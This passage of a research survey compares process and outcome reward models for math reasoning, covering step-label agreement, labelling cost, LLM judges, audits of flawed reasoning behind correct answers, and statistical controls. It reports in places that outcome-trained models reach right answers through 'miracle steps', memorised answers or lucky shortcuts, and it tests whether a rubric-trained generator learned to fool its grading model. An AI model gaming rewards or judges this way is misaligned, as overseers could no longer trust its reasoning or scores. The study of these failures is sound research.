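The first three experts, who were mathematically trained and had a reference solution, all agreed on about 66% of the retained solutions. The share drops to about 46% when the solutions that the researchers discarded for lack of agreement are included, since the experts were never unanimous on those. Some of the disagreement arises because experts can agree that a solution is faulty but place the first error at different steps.

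Having experts vote and discarding the solutions they can't agree on makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than real use would be. A PRM's score of 56.5 on ProcessBench covers only solutions on which experts could agree. In training or in a tutoring program, the PRM would also have to judge solutions like the 30% that were discarded.

The boundaries between steps can also cause disagreement. Some models split their solutions into many fragments, while others put several arguments in one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues had a language model redo the paragraph breaks before the experts labeled the steps, and they removed solutions whose final answer changed as a result.

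*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used reviews instead of votes to resolve disagreements about labels. The benchmark contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which are open-ended. An annotator labelled every step of a solution with the official solution available, and three rounds of review followed. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Annotators had to reject any step that applied a theorem without meeting its conditions or relied on an earlier mistake, even if the step's own logic was sound. These rules are stricter about justification than DeepMind's, so a solution could pass DeepMind's procedure and fail this one.

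Pandit and colleagues give no agreement rate in their description of the reviews. Unlike voting, review keeps difficult solutions in the benchmark, but the final labels do not show which of them were disputed. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) used a related method for whole proofs. Two experts independently graded 48 solutions from 0 to 7, then discussed their differences and agreed on one grade for each solution.

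In the part of FindTheFlaws closest to mathematics, the researchers mostly avoided the problem of locating errors by planting them. They took 187 questions with expert-written solutions, had GPT-4 insert an error into each solution and name the step, then checked and revised the results by hand. They kept only 95 questions, dropping the others because the original solution was wrong or too brief to verify, or because the inserted error was unreasonable. A planted error may not resemble the mistakes a model makes when it isn't asked to insert one, an objection Pandit and colleagues raise about another benchmark with inserted errors.

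FindTheFlaws keeps and labels reviewers' disagreements about its arguments on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. It counts a sentence as ambiguous if only one reviewer objects to it, and between 16% and 23% of the sentences in each field were ambiguous. Under the same rule, most of DeepMind's trace errors would have been ambiguous.

### What human labels cost

Neither of the two studies that started this line of research reports what its labels cost. Uesato and colleagues state that DeepMind's policy is to pay at least a local living wage, but they give neither a total nor the hours worked. Lightman and colleagues hired their labellers with help from the company Scale, and they mention the high cost of human feedback several times. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* calls the cost of such labelling prohibitive but doesn't give a figure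 either.

Zheng and colleagues' agreement figures give a rough estimate of how many expert readings ProcessBench required. The 3,400 retained solutions took about 11,900 readings. If five experts read every discarded solution, those took another 7,300, bringing the total to more than five readings for each solution in the benchmark.

Hard2Verify has the clearest figures on labelling time. A solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. For 200 solutions this comes to 510 hours, consistent with the stated total of over 500. The benchmark has 1,860 steps, so each step label took about 16 minutes of expert time. At that rate, a training set the size of PRM800K would take some 215,000 hours, or more than a hundred people working full time for a year. OpenAI's labels must have taken far less time each, because solutions to MATH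 problems are shorter and easier to check, and the labellers stopped at the first mistake. But labelling olympiad proofs to train a PRM would take closer to Hard2Verify's time per step.

Expert work takes a lot of time outside mathematics too. The clinicians in FindTheFlaws reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Recchia and colleagues still marked 97 of the 319 questions as unreliable, because neither of the two clinicians who answered each one had chosen the answer in the key.

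### Labels written by models

By 2023, a language model could label steps in solutions to grade-school problems almost as reliably as a person. In the OVM experiment, GPT-4's labels agreed with those of human annotators almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other. In 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 23 general language models on much harder mathematics in Hard2Verify, comparing the models' labels for every step with the human labels. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

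| Labeller | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | All steps matched | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 88% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 84% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 81% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96.8% | 15.3% | 63% | 0.14 |
| "Correct" for every step | 100% | 0% | 58% | 0 |

Weak labellers fail by accepting wrong steps. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct caught fewer than one wrong step in six, and it matched the human labels only slightly more often than a rule that marks every step correct. The Qwen researchers used this model as their judge when they compared sources of step labels. Their problems were generally easier, so its labels were surely better there. Still, the result helps explain why a PRM trained on the judge's labels found fewer errors on olympiad problems than one trained on human labels.

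The mistakes that models miss are often gaps in an argument rather than false statements. In a solution to one problem from the 2023 olympiad shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an identity holds in general after proving it at a single point. The human annotators rejected the step, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also found errors more easily in Claude's solutions than in those of the two stronger solvers. Model-written labels are therefore likely to be least reliable on solutions from the best generators, which developers most want to check.

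Pandit and colleagues don't give a price for the model labels, but they limited each model to 32,000 tokens per solution. Labelling the whole benchmark therefore took a model at most 6.4 million tokens, compared with 500 hours of expert work. Good labels require more tokens, which reduces the saving. When gpt-oss-120B reasoned at length instead of briefly, its combined score for accepting correct steps and catching wrong ones rose from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote over many short checks, which might seem cheaper, barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

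Developers can also use computation to check labels for agreement, much as Zheng and colleagues used expert time. The Qwen researchers kept a sample only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed, which left half of their 3 million samples. Developers can accept this loss when no person has read the solutions. But two automatic methods can agree on a wrong label, for example when a sloppy step leads to the right answer and the judge misses the flaw.

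The figures for GPT-5 and other models of that period are a year old, and newer models probably label better. It is harder to say how close any of them comes to a human expert on such problems. GPT-5 matched the final labels on 88% of steps, but those labels had gone through three rounds of review, and the annotators could consult language models. A fair comparison would need the rate at which a single expert, working alone, matched the same labels.

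## Audits of the reasoning behind right answers

In DeepMind's 2022 experiment, annotators found a wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-only generator's right answers and 11.4% of the imitation generator's. The experiment used grade-school problems and a model that is weak by today's standards. Most later experiments graded only final answers, but a few audits have since checked the reasoning of stronger models on harder problems.

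### False positives in openly released models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions to problems from MATH, the AIME competition and Omni-MATH. The solutions came from general-purpose Llama 3 models and from Qwen2.5-Math models, which specialise in mathematics. Annotators marked a solution with the right answer as a false positive if it had missing essential steps, a logical error, a miscalculation or a misread concept. They ignored small errors that didn't affect the answer. The false-positive rate is the share of right-answer solutions marked this way. DeepMind's trace error is the same ratio, but with different rules for what counts as an error.

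One Llama solution to an AIME problem has seven headed steps, such as "Derive a formula for the sum of intersection sizes", but none of them contains a calculation. The solution then gives the correct answer, 245. Another problem is to find the largest possible value of |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*| if the quadratic *ax*² + *bx* + *c* stays between −1 and 1 for every *x* from 0 to 1. A Qwen model assumes that the quadratic equals 1 at both ends and −1 in the middle, which gives the correct answer, 17. It checks that this quadratic meets the condition but never shows that no other quadratic gives a larger value.

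DeepMind's annotators might have passed the second solution, since they looked for false statements and steps that had to be undone, and this solution's fault is a missing argument. Harder problems leave more room for such gaps, so a higher false-positive rate on competition problems than on GSM8K reflects stricter grading as well as worse reasoning.

The false-positive rate of the largest Qwen model rose with the difficulty of the dataset. On AIME, the general-purpose models had much higher rates than the mathematical ones. Even the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than the Llama model with 70 billion, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. These models differ in pretraining text, fine-tuning and size, so the audit can't show which caused the difference. An audit of released models can measure how common flawed reasoning is, but measuring the effect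 of a training method would require generators that started from the same model and differed only in the feedback they received.

Wang and colleagues also drew more solutions per problem, up to 256, and used a reward model to choose among them. Accuracy rose whether a program or a person did the grading, but the gap between the two persisted. The gap was much wider under Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *K* solutions has the right final answer. Suppose a model never reasons soundly on some problem but reaches the right answer by luck once in 100 attempts. Pass@256 will then count the problem as solved 92% of the time. A perfect reward model that had to choose sound solutions would therefore score lower than Pass@K, which researchers often treat as the upper limit for choosing among the solutions.

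### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted false positives by type. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on final answers, and took four of its solutions to each of 170 problems. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a list of categories, and four annotators with advanced training in mathematics read the solutions and revised the list.

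| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Checks *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the pattern for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the right answer after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, as the largest one happens to be | 18 |
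| Irrelevant errors | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The categories vary in seriousness. A teacher might take off one mark for an unchecked division by *x*, but cancelling the sixes in 16/64 shows that the solver doesn't understand fractions.

A miracle step suggests that the model already had the answer. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without writing out any reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, the list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The list included the right answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other false positives.

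Mang and colleagues think memorisation is a likely contributor, since the model may have seen the problems and answers during pretraining. They say that the evidence is only correlational, and with about 20 miracle steps the difference between 83% and 63% is uncertain. Training on final answers rewards the model for a correct answer regardless of where the answer came from.

They then tested four leading models of September 2025 on 32 problems, with one solution per problem, and had people read the results.

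| Model | Right answers out of 32 | Flawed among them | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary problems. Mang and colleagues chose problems that their 4-billion-parameter model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only through flawed reasoning. Such problems have a tempting shortcut to the right answer. The samples are also small, so even for problems of this kind, four flawed solutions out of 29 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 31%. The annotators add that o4-mini wrote so tersely that they sometimes couldn't tell whether its argument was valid, which may have raised its rate.

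The test does show that much stronger models still make such mistakes. One problem is to find how many pairs of positive numbers (*a*, *b*) satisfy an equation. Claude found one pair by trial, reported some failed attempts to find others, and concluded that there was only one. The conclusion was right, but a few failed attempts don't prove it.

### Rubric rewards against outcome rewards

Mang and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, which released models can't provide. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO for 200 steps on the same set of about 9,000 problems. One copy received a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other received a score from a reward model that graded the whole solution against a rubric written for that problem.

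Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, which are worth ten points each and give credit for any valid method. A rubric might award points for verifying each property a proof relies on and for stating how those properties lead to the conclusion. Gemini then marked sample solutions with the rubrics, and a separate 4-billion-parameter reward model learned to reproduce its marks.

This reward is based on the quality of the reasoning, but the generator receives only one number for the whole solution. Like the whole-solution labels in OpenAI's controlled experiment, that number doesn't show where the mistake is. Training with this reward tests whether rewarding sound reasoning helps, but not whether labels on individual steps would help more.

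The rubric-trained generator did better on all four benchmarks. The table gives the results on AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts per problem. The middle column is calculated from the reported gaps.

| Reward in training | Right final answer at least once | Right answer with reasoning that Gemini accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric | 83.9% | 62.6% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain in the last column is about 11 problems. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks for training the reward model and judged the results, so the rubric-trained generator could have learned to write solutions that Gemini rates highly. Human annotators labeled about 860 right-answer solutions from the two generators, which allows a check on this.

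| Reward in training | Right answers read | Sound | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 403 | 251 | 152 | 38% |
| Rubric | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33% |

Gemini accepted eight of the 152 flawed solutions from the outcome-trained generator and only one of the 153 from the rubric-trained one, so there is no sign that the rubric-trained generator had learned to fool it. Gemini's more common mistake was to flag sound solutions. The annotators judged 93 of the 388 solutions it flagged to be sound, or about a quarter, although Mang and colleagues write that it makes "very few spurious accusations". The 98% precision they cite is for the solutions that Gemini accepted.

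The human labels also show a smaller effect on trace error than the AIME results might suggest. Each generator wrote four solutions per problem. The rubric-trained one produced 53 more sound solutions, a clear improvement, but just as many flawed ones. Its share of flawed solutions was about four points lower, with a standard error of at least three points. The reasoning on problems that both generators solved may have improved by more than this, because the extra right answers probably came from harder problems, where flaws are more common. A comparison limited to the problems both solved would show whether it did.

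The mix of flaws seems to have changed more than the total. By Gemini's classification, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. But this count left out every solution that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric. Training on rubrics teaches a generator to get full marks, so the count may have missed more of the rubric-trained generator's remaining flaws than of the other generator's.

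One problem in the paper shows how the change in kind can matter. Each round of a process reflects a point in the *x*-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the *y*-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the solver must find where it started. Two rounds bring any point back to its starting position, so the answer is also (−7, −1). The outcome-trained generator counted each of the three moves as a full round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still right because undoing any even number of rounds gives the same result. The rubric-trained generator proved that two rounds cancel out and gave the answer, then made an error in an unnecessary check. Both solutions count as false positives, although only the first depended on luck.

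The advantage may come as much from Gemini as from the kind of feedback. The outcome-trained generator learned from an answer key, while the rubric-trained one also learned, indirectly, from a much stronger model's knowledge of how to solve each problem. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this, but because of the cost they did not test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics. Even that test would not remove the difference between learning from an answer key and learning from a stronger model.

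### Do final-answer rewards improve reasoning too?

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a generator rewarded only for right answers also learns to reason better. Yue and colleagues had found that a base model often matches its reinforcement-trained version on Pass@K when *K* is large, which suggested that training only makes the model find its existing solutions sooner. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base model's right answers are lucky.

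Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a solution as a success only if the final answer and the reasoning are both right. Suppose we draw *G* solutions to a problem, *C* of them have the right answer, and *D* of those also have sound reasoning. Then

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

With ten solutions, four right answers and only one sound argument, Pass@5 is 98% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

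Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning on final answers. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every *K* up to 1,024. In one problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, for example, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and still got the right answer, 480. The gap was less apparent on the easier MATH and AMC problems, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

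They also offer a theorem to explain why this should happen. It assumes that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose a generator writes 300 sound solutions to a problem and 700 flawed ones, and 270 of the sound solutions and 140 of the flawed ones reach the right answer. Under GRPO, a right answer then has an advantage of about +1.2 and a wrong one about −0.8. The sound solutions average +1.0 and the flawed ones −0.4, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

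We can conclude less about trace error from the theorem. The 140 lucky solutions get the same +1.2 as the sound ones with right answers. If training only made right-answer solutions more common, in proportion to how often they occur now, the share of flawed solutions would fall from 70% to 34%. But 34% of right-answer solutions were already flawed, so trace error would not change. This fits DeepMind's finding that final-answer training after imitation lowered final-answer error but left trace error roughly unchanged. Wen and colleagues suggest that flawed reasoning also becomes less likely to succeed as training goes on, but they don't prove it, and training still rewards the flawed solutions that do succeed.

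Their own training run gives some evidence that trace error can fall. The share of right answers with sound reasoning, which is 100% minus trace error, rose steadily but slowly from the first steps. After 180 steps, the generator answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

These results are consistent with the comparison by Mang and colleagues. Wen and colleagues compared a model trained on outcomes with one that had no reinforcement learning, while Mang and colleagues compared outcome rewards with rubric rewards. Outcome rewards may improve reasoning, and rewarding the reasoning itself may improve it more. However, both claims rest largely on a language model's judgement of which solutions are sound.

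### How well the judges read

Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as their judge. It read every solution three times, and they reported results when a majority of the readings had to approve a solution, as well as under stricter and looser rules. They checked some difficult cases by hand and found the judge reliable.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this judge and two larger ones by adding errors to solutions. They took 720 solutions with right answers to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four altered copies of each. The table shows how often each judge accepted the reasoning. The third row is calculated from the reported drops.

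| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Wen and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the working deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer put in throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

No judge reacted to a wrong number in the middle of the working. The two larger judges reacted strongly to a wrong final answer. They reacted less strongly when the same wrong number appeared throughout the solution, even though that solution contains more errors. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges mainly check whether the working agrees with the answer. The judge from the original study accepted most wrong answers as well.

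This weakens the evidence for CoT-Pass@K, although a changed number is a mild test. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used the changed number, and a reader could reasonably dismiss an isolated wrong number as a typo. The judges do respond to some features of real solutions. Qwen3.6 approved only 62% of the right-answer solutions by Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues studied, compared with 95% for newer models. It may have rejected the others because their arguments had real gaps, or because they were short and untidy. Reinforcement learning changes how a model writes as well as how it reasons, so a judge that responds to style could produce the lead that Wen and colleagues report.

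CoT-Pass@K adds little to Pass@K for the newer models. With 64 solutions per problem, the difference between the two measures averaged 19.7 points for the Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 for the newer ones, which have up to 9 billion parameters. Newer models may reason better, or they may make mistakes that the judges can't detect, and the error test makes it hard to tell which.

Judges differ a good deal in how well they detect flawed reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 97% of the solutions that Mang and colleagues' annotators had marked as flawed, which contained a model's natural mistakes rather than planted ones. But Taşaltı and colleagues cite concurrent work by Sun and colleagues in which leading models accepted as flawless up to half of a set of solutions with valid answers but invalid reasoning.

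The choice of judge can also change the rate that an audit reports. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) audits right answers on difficult science benchmarks. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions, while two other models flagged 21.6% of them. Experts who checked the flags found that the auditors had mistaken honest errors for fabrication and standard approximations for attempts to change the problem. About 3% of the sampled questions were defective, with a wrong reference answer or impossible conditions, and two of these had led to false accusations.

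### Grading written proofs

When a problem asks for a proof, the grader has to read the argument, and a lucky final answer can't earn credit. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) used a language model to grade proofs from 0 to 7 with a reference solution, and counted a problem as solved if its proof got 5 or more. A panel of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists then graded 50 of the proofs without seeing the model's grades. In 48 cases, the panel agreed with the model on whether the problem was solved. In the other two, the panel accepted a proof the model had given 0.

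The exact grades matched in only 30 cases, and the panel gave the higher grade in the other 20. Neither the panel nor the model gave any proof a grade from 1 to 4, so the sample had few borderline cases, where agreement would be harder. Even so, this judge did much better than those in the error tests by Taşaltı and colleagues. Having a reference solution may have helped, since their judges saw only the problem and the solution being graded.

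Human grading becomes harder to arrange as the mathematics gets more advanced. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) relies on one person's reading of eight proofs, and warns that eight is too few for general claims and that a single reader may have blind spots.

Proof grades could test DeepMind's finding more directly than trace error can. Graders can mark every proof, including failed ones, so they could compare two generators on the same problems. The test would need two generators trained from the same model, one on final answers and one on steps, and graders who don't know which one wrote each proof.

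## What else differed between the groups compared

None of the main experiments changed only the kind of feedback. The PRM and the ORM usually also learned from different solutions, in very different numbers, and had different labellers. Some of these differences favoured the PRM and others the ORM, so a published gap may be larger or smaller than the effect of the feedback alone.

### How much information a label carries

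Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling steps at the first mistake, partly to simplify the comparison with outcome labels. The only information the step labels add to the outcome labels is then the location of the first mistake in an incorrect solution.

If a wrong solution has *n* steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, its location gives log₂(*n*) bits of extra information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For ten steps, this is 3.3 bits, or less if mistakes tend to occur in predictable places.

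The verdict on the whole solution is worth one bit at most, and less if it is easy to predict. If a share *p* of the solutions is correct, the two kinds of label are worth

$$I_{\text{outcome}} = H_b(p), \qquad I_{\text{process}} \le H_b(p) + (1-p)\log_2 n$$

where *H_b(p)* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The table gives the results for ten-step solutions.

| Share of solutions that are correct | Verdict only | Verdict and location | Ratio |
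|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.80 bits | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 2.66 bits | 2.7 |
| 2% | 0.14 bits | 3.40 bits | 24 |

The last row quantifies Lightman and colleagues' argument that the label "incorrect" teaches a reward model little on hard problems.

The human labels in OpenAI's large-scale experiment carried more information than this calculation accounts for, because they also distinguished steps that make progress from neutral ones. The PRM learned to predict this difference, so even on correct solutions it received information that the ORM lacked.

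Outcome labels for the same problem also overlap in information, because a program derives them all from one reference answer. If the answer to a GSM8K problem could be any whole number below 1,000, knowing it provides about 10 bits, so the labels on 96 solutions to that problem can add no more than that to what the solutions already contain. DeepMind's 683,000 outcome labels would then provide at most 71,000 bits. Its annotators made 1,560 decisions about solutions that averaged six steps, which provided at most 4,500 bits. The ORM had 438 times as many labelled solutions, but by this estimate its labels provided only about 16 times as much information as the step labels.

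Jia and colleagues argue that outcome data need not be statistically harder to learn from, but their theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. A final-answer check is not a sum, since one bad step can turn nine good ones into a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) suggests that this matters. It divides an attempt of *H* steps into *m* segments and gives feedback on each. When the feedback is a sum of rewards, more segments hardly speed up learning. When it is binary, they speed it up significantly, and the bounds on the reward lost during learning depend on

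$$\exp\left(\frac{H\, r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where *r*ₘₐₓ is an upper bound on the rewards. With ten steps and *r*ₘₐₓ = 1, this term is 148 for a single segment and 1.6 for ten. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds a fundamental gap between outcome and step feedback when the learner has to explore to collect its own data. These theorems describe much simpler settings than the training of a language model, so they can't predict the size of any gap in the experiments.

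### What a fair test should hold equal

A researcher could give the PRM and the ORM the same number of solutions, the same number of labels, the same amount of information or the same budget. Which model does better can depend on this choice. Suppose that an ORM needs ten times as many solutions as a PRM to rank equally well, that each solution has ten steps, and that a solution with human step labels costs a hundred times as much as one with an automatic answer check. The ORM is trained on 10,000 solutions in every row.

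| Held equal | Solutions for the PRM | Better reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 10,000 | PRM |
| Labels, at one per step | 1,000 | Tie |
| Information, if half the solutions are correct | 3,760 | PRM |
| Information, if 2% are correct | 416 | ORM |
| Cost | 100 | ORM |

Comparing the two models on equal numbers of solutions tests whether knowing the location of a mistake helps, and OpenAI's small-scale experiment did this. Comparing them at equal cost is useful to a developer choosing a method. A comparison at equal information is harder to interpret. If only the number of bits mattered, the two models would always tie, so this comparison would show whether a bit about the location of a mistake is more useful than a bit about whether the solution is correct.

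Uesato and colleagues came closest to comparing how much human labelling each method required. They counted the tokens of human labelling per problem, but only for their generators, and the process-supervised generators were trained to imitate written solutions.

### The budgets in the two original studies

| Experiment | Solutions for the PRM | Solutions for the ORM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 1,560 | 7,118 × 96 ≈ 683,000 | 1 : 438 |
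| OpenAI, large models | 75,000 | 12,000 × 100 = 1.2 million | 1 : 16 |
| OpenAI, small models | 12,000 to 2.4 million | The same | 1 : 1 |

DeepMind probably did not train its ORM on the whole pool. Uesato and colleagues kept the version of each reward model with the best validation loss before 2,000 training steps. If each step processed 256 solutions, as in their fine-tuning, the ORM was trained on at most 512,000. They also say the ORM needed roughly 20 times as many steps as fine-tuning, which took 70, and this suggests about 360,000 solutions. At the same batch size, the PRM would have gone through its entire dataset every six steps.

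Both groups concentrated their human labelling on hard cases and trained the ORM on ordinary ones. If active learning made OpenAI's labelling 2.6 times as efficient, as results from the small models suggest, the large PRM's 75,000 solutions were equivalent to about 195,000 random ones. That is still only about a sixth of the ORM's 1.2 million.

OpenAI's two experiments also differ in how the base models were trained. Lightman and colleagues included about 500 million tokens of "critiques grading data" in the large models' extra mathematical training but left it out for the small models. At each size, both reward models started from the same training, so this doesn't bias either comparison. But a model already trained on many critiques may need fewer step labels to become a good PRM, which makes it harder to apply results from one size to the other.

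### What chance could explain

Even with equal budgets, two equally good methods would rarely get exactly the same score. If two systems answer shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of *N* problems correctly, and we treat the two results as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{N}}$$

The table applies this to the main comparisons. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each difference.

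| Comparison | Problems | Difference in points | Standard error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, imitation over outcome-only | 1,319 | 1.2 | 1.6 | −2.0 to 4.4 |
| DeepMind, PRM over ORM | 1,319 | 0.7 | 1.4 | −2.0 to 3.4 |
| OpenAI, PRM over ORM, large models | 500 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 0.5 to 11.1 |
| Palandye and colleagues, process over outcome reward | 1,319 | 10.0 | 1.9 | 6.2 to 13.7 |

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that their PRM got 14.1% of answers wrong and their ORM 14.8%. The difference is half a standard error, well within noise. They would have needed about 20,000 test problems for a difference of this size to reach two standard errors. The result also doesn't establish that the two methods are equal, since it is consistent with a PRM that is three percentage points better.

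OpenAI's gap between process and outcome supervision, 78.2% against 72.4%, is 2.1 standard errors. Its uncertainty range overlaps with that of DeepMind's gap, and the two gaps differ by 5.1 points, with a standard error of about 3.0. The conflict between the two results, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the number of labels, could therefore be partly chance. The OVM experiment makes this less likely, because it also found almost no difference on GSM8K, with millions of step labels.

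The formula treats the two scores as unrelated, but both reward models chose from the same solutions to the same problems. They will nearly always agree on a problem that almost every attempt solves, and on one that no attempt solves. A paired test ignores these problems and counts only the disagreements. If *b* is the number of problems that only the PRM gets right and *c* the number that only the ORM gets right, the test statistic is

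$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

OpenAI's scores fix *b* − *c* at 29, but the paper doesn't give *b* and *c* separately. The table shows three possibilities.

| Only the PRM right | Only the ORM right | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 79 | 2.1 |
| 59 | 30 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 10 | 4.1 |

The first row shows what we would expect if the two models' successes were unrelated, and it matches the unpaired result. The more often the models agree, the stronger the evidence from the same 29-problem difference. OpenAI has released the scored solutions, so anyone can count how often the models disagree.

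Pairing could also matter in the DeepMind comparison. The PRM started from the trained ORM and was then trained at a twentieth of the fine-tuning learning rate, so the two may have made very similar choices. Even so, a nine-problem lead would reach two standard errors only if they disagreed on at most 20 of the 1,319 problems.

A paired test accounts only for the choice of test problems, but a second training run with the same labels would also give a slightly different model. If results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, having one run per method would add a standard error of 2.8 points to the difference and raise OpenAI's combined standard error to 3.9 points. The 5.8-point gap would then be only 1.5 standard errors. OpenAI used three seeds for each kind of label in its small-scale experiment but reports no repeated training runs for the large models. Palandye and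 colleagues ran each reward once, so the same caution applies to their ten-point gap.

### Labellers, reference solutions and scoring rules

In both DeepMind's experiment and OpenAI's large-scale one, people supplied the PRM's labels and a program supplied the ORM's. The gap between the two reward models therefore reflects both the value of locating a mistake and the value of having a person read the solution. A person who has looked for the first mistake has also decided whether the solution is correct, so the researchers could have trained an ORM on those decisions as a control, without any more labelling. Neither group reports doing so with the human labels. In its small-scale experiment, OpenAI used the large PRM as the labeller instead of people.

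DeepMind's annotators also saw a full reference solution, whereas the ORM's labels depended only on the solution's last number. Some of the solution's content may have reached the PRM through the step labels. OpenAI's labellers saw only the final answer, which the ORM's labels also used. Palandye and colleagues' process reward matches calculations directly against the reference solution, so it conveys the most information from the solution of the three. They also penalised overlong solutions in the process reward but not in the outcome reward.

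DeepMind used the same scoring rule for both of its reward models, weighting votes by the predicted probability that a solution is correct. OpenAI used different rules for its large PRM and ORM. It chose the PRM's rule using the test problems, but that choice accounts for at most 0.8 points of the 5.8-point gap between the two models.

A reward model should also do better on solutions like those it was trained on. DeepMind's PRM and ORM were both trained on solutions from the same imitation generator whose solutions they ranked, so this comparison is fair. DeepMind's reinforcement learning runs are less comparable with one another. In runs that started from the prompted base model, Uesato and colleagues retrained the ORM after every round and discarded old solutions. They kept the reward model fixed and reused solutions from earlier rounds when training started from the imitation generator.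 Preliminary tests had shown that retraining made little difference in these later runs, but the two sets of runs still differ in more than their starting point.

In OpenAI's small-scale experiment, all the reward models were trained on solutions from the generator they ranked. The large PRM that labelled those solutions had been trained only on solutions from GPT-4, a much stronger model.

In the table, "controlled" means that the factor was the same for both groups. In the last column, it means that the researchers repeated the training.

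| Study | Choice of solutions | Number of solutions | Labeller | Scoring rule | Reference solutions | Match between reward model and generator | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, PRM and ORM | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Controlled | Uncontrolled | Controlled | Not reported |
| OpenAI, large models | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Controlled | Controlled | Uncontrolled |
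| OpenAI, small models, step labels and whole-solution verdicts | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Uncontrolled | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| Palandye and colleagues, process and outcome rewards | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | No reward model | Uncontrolled |

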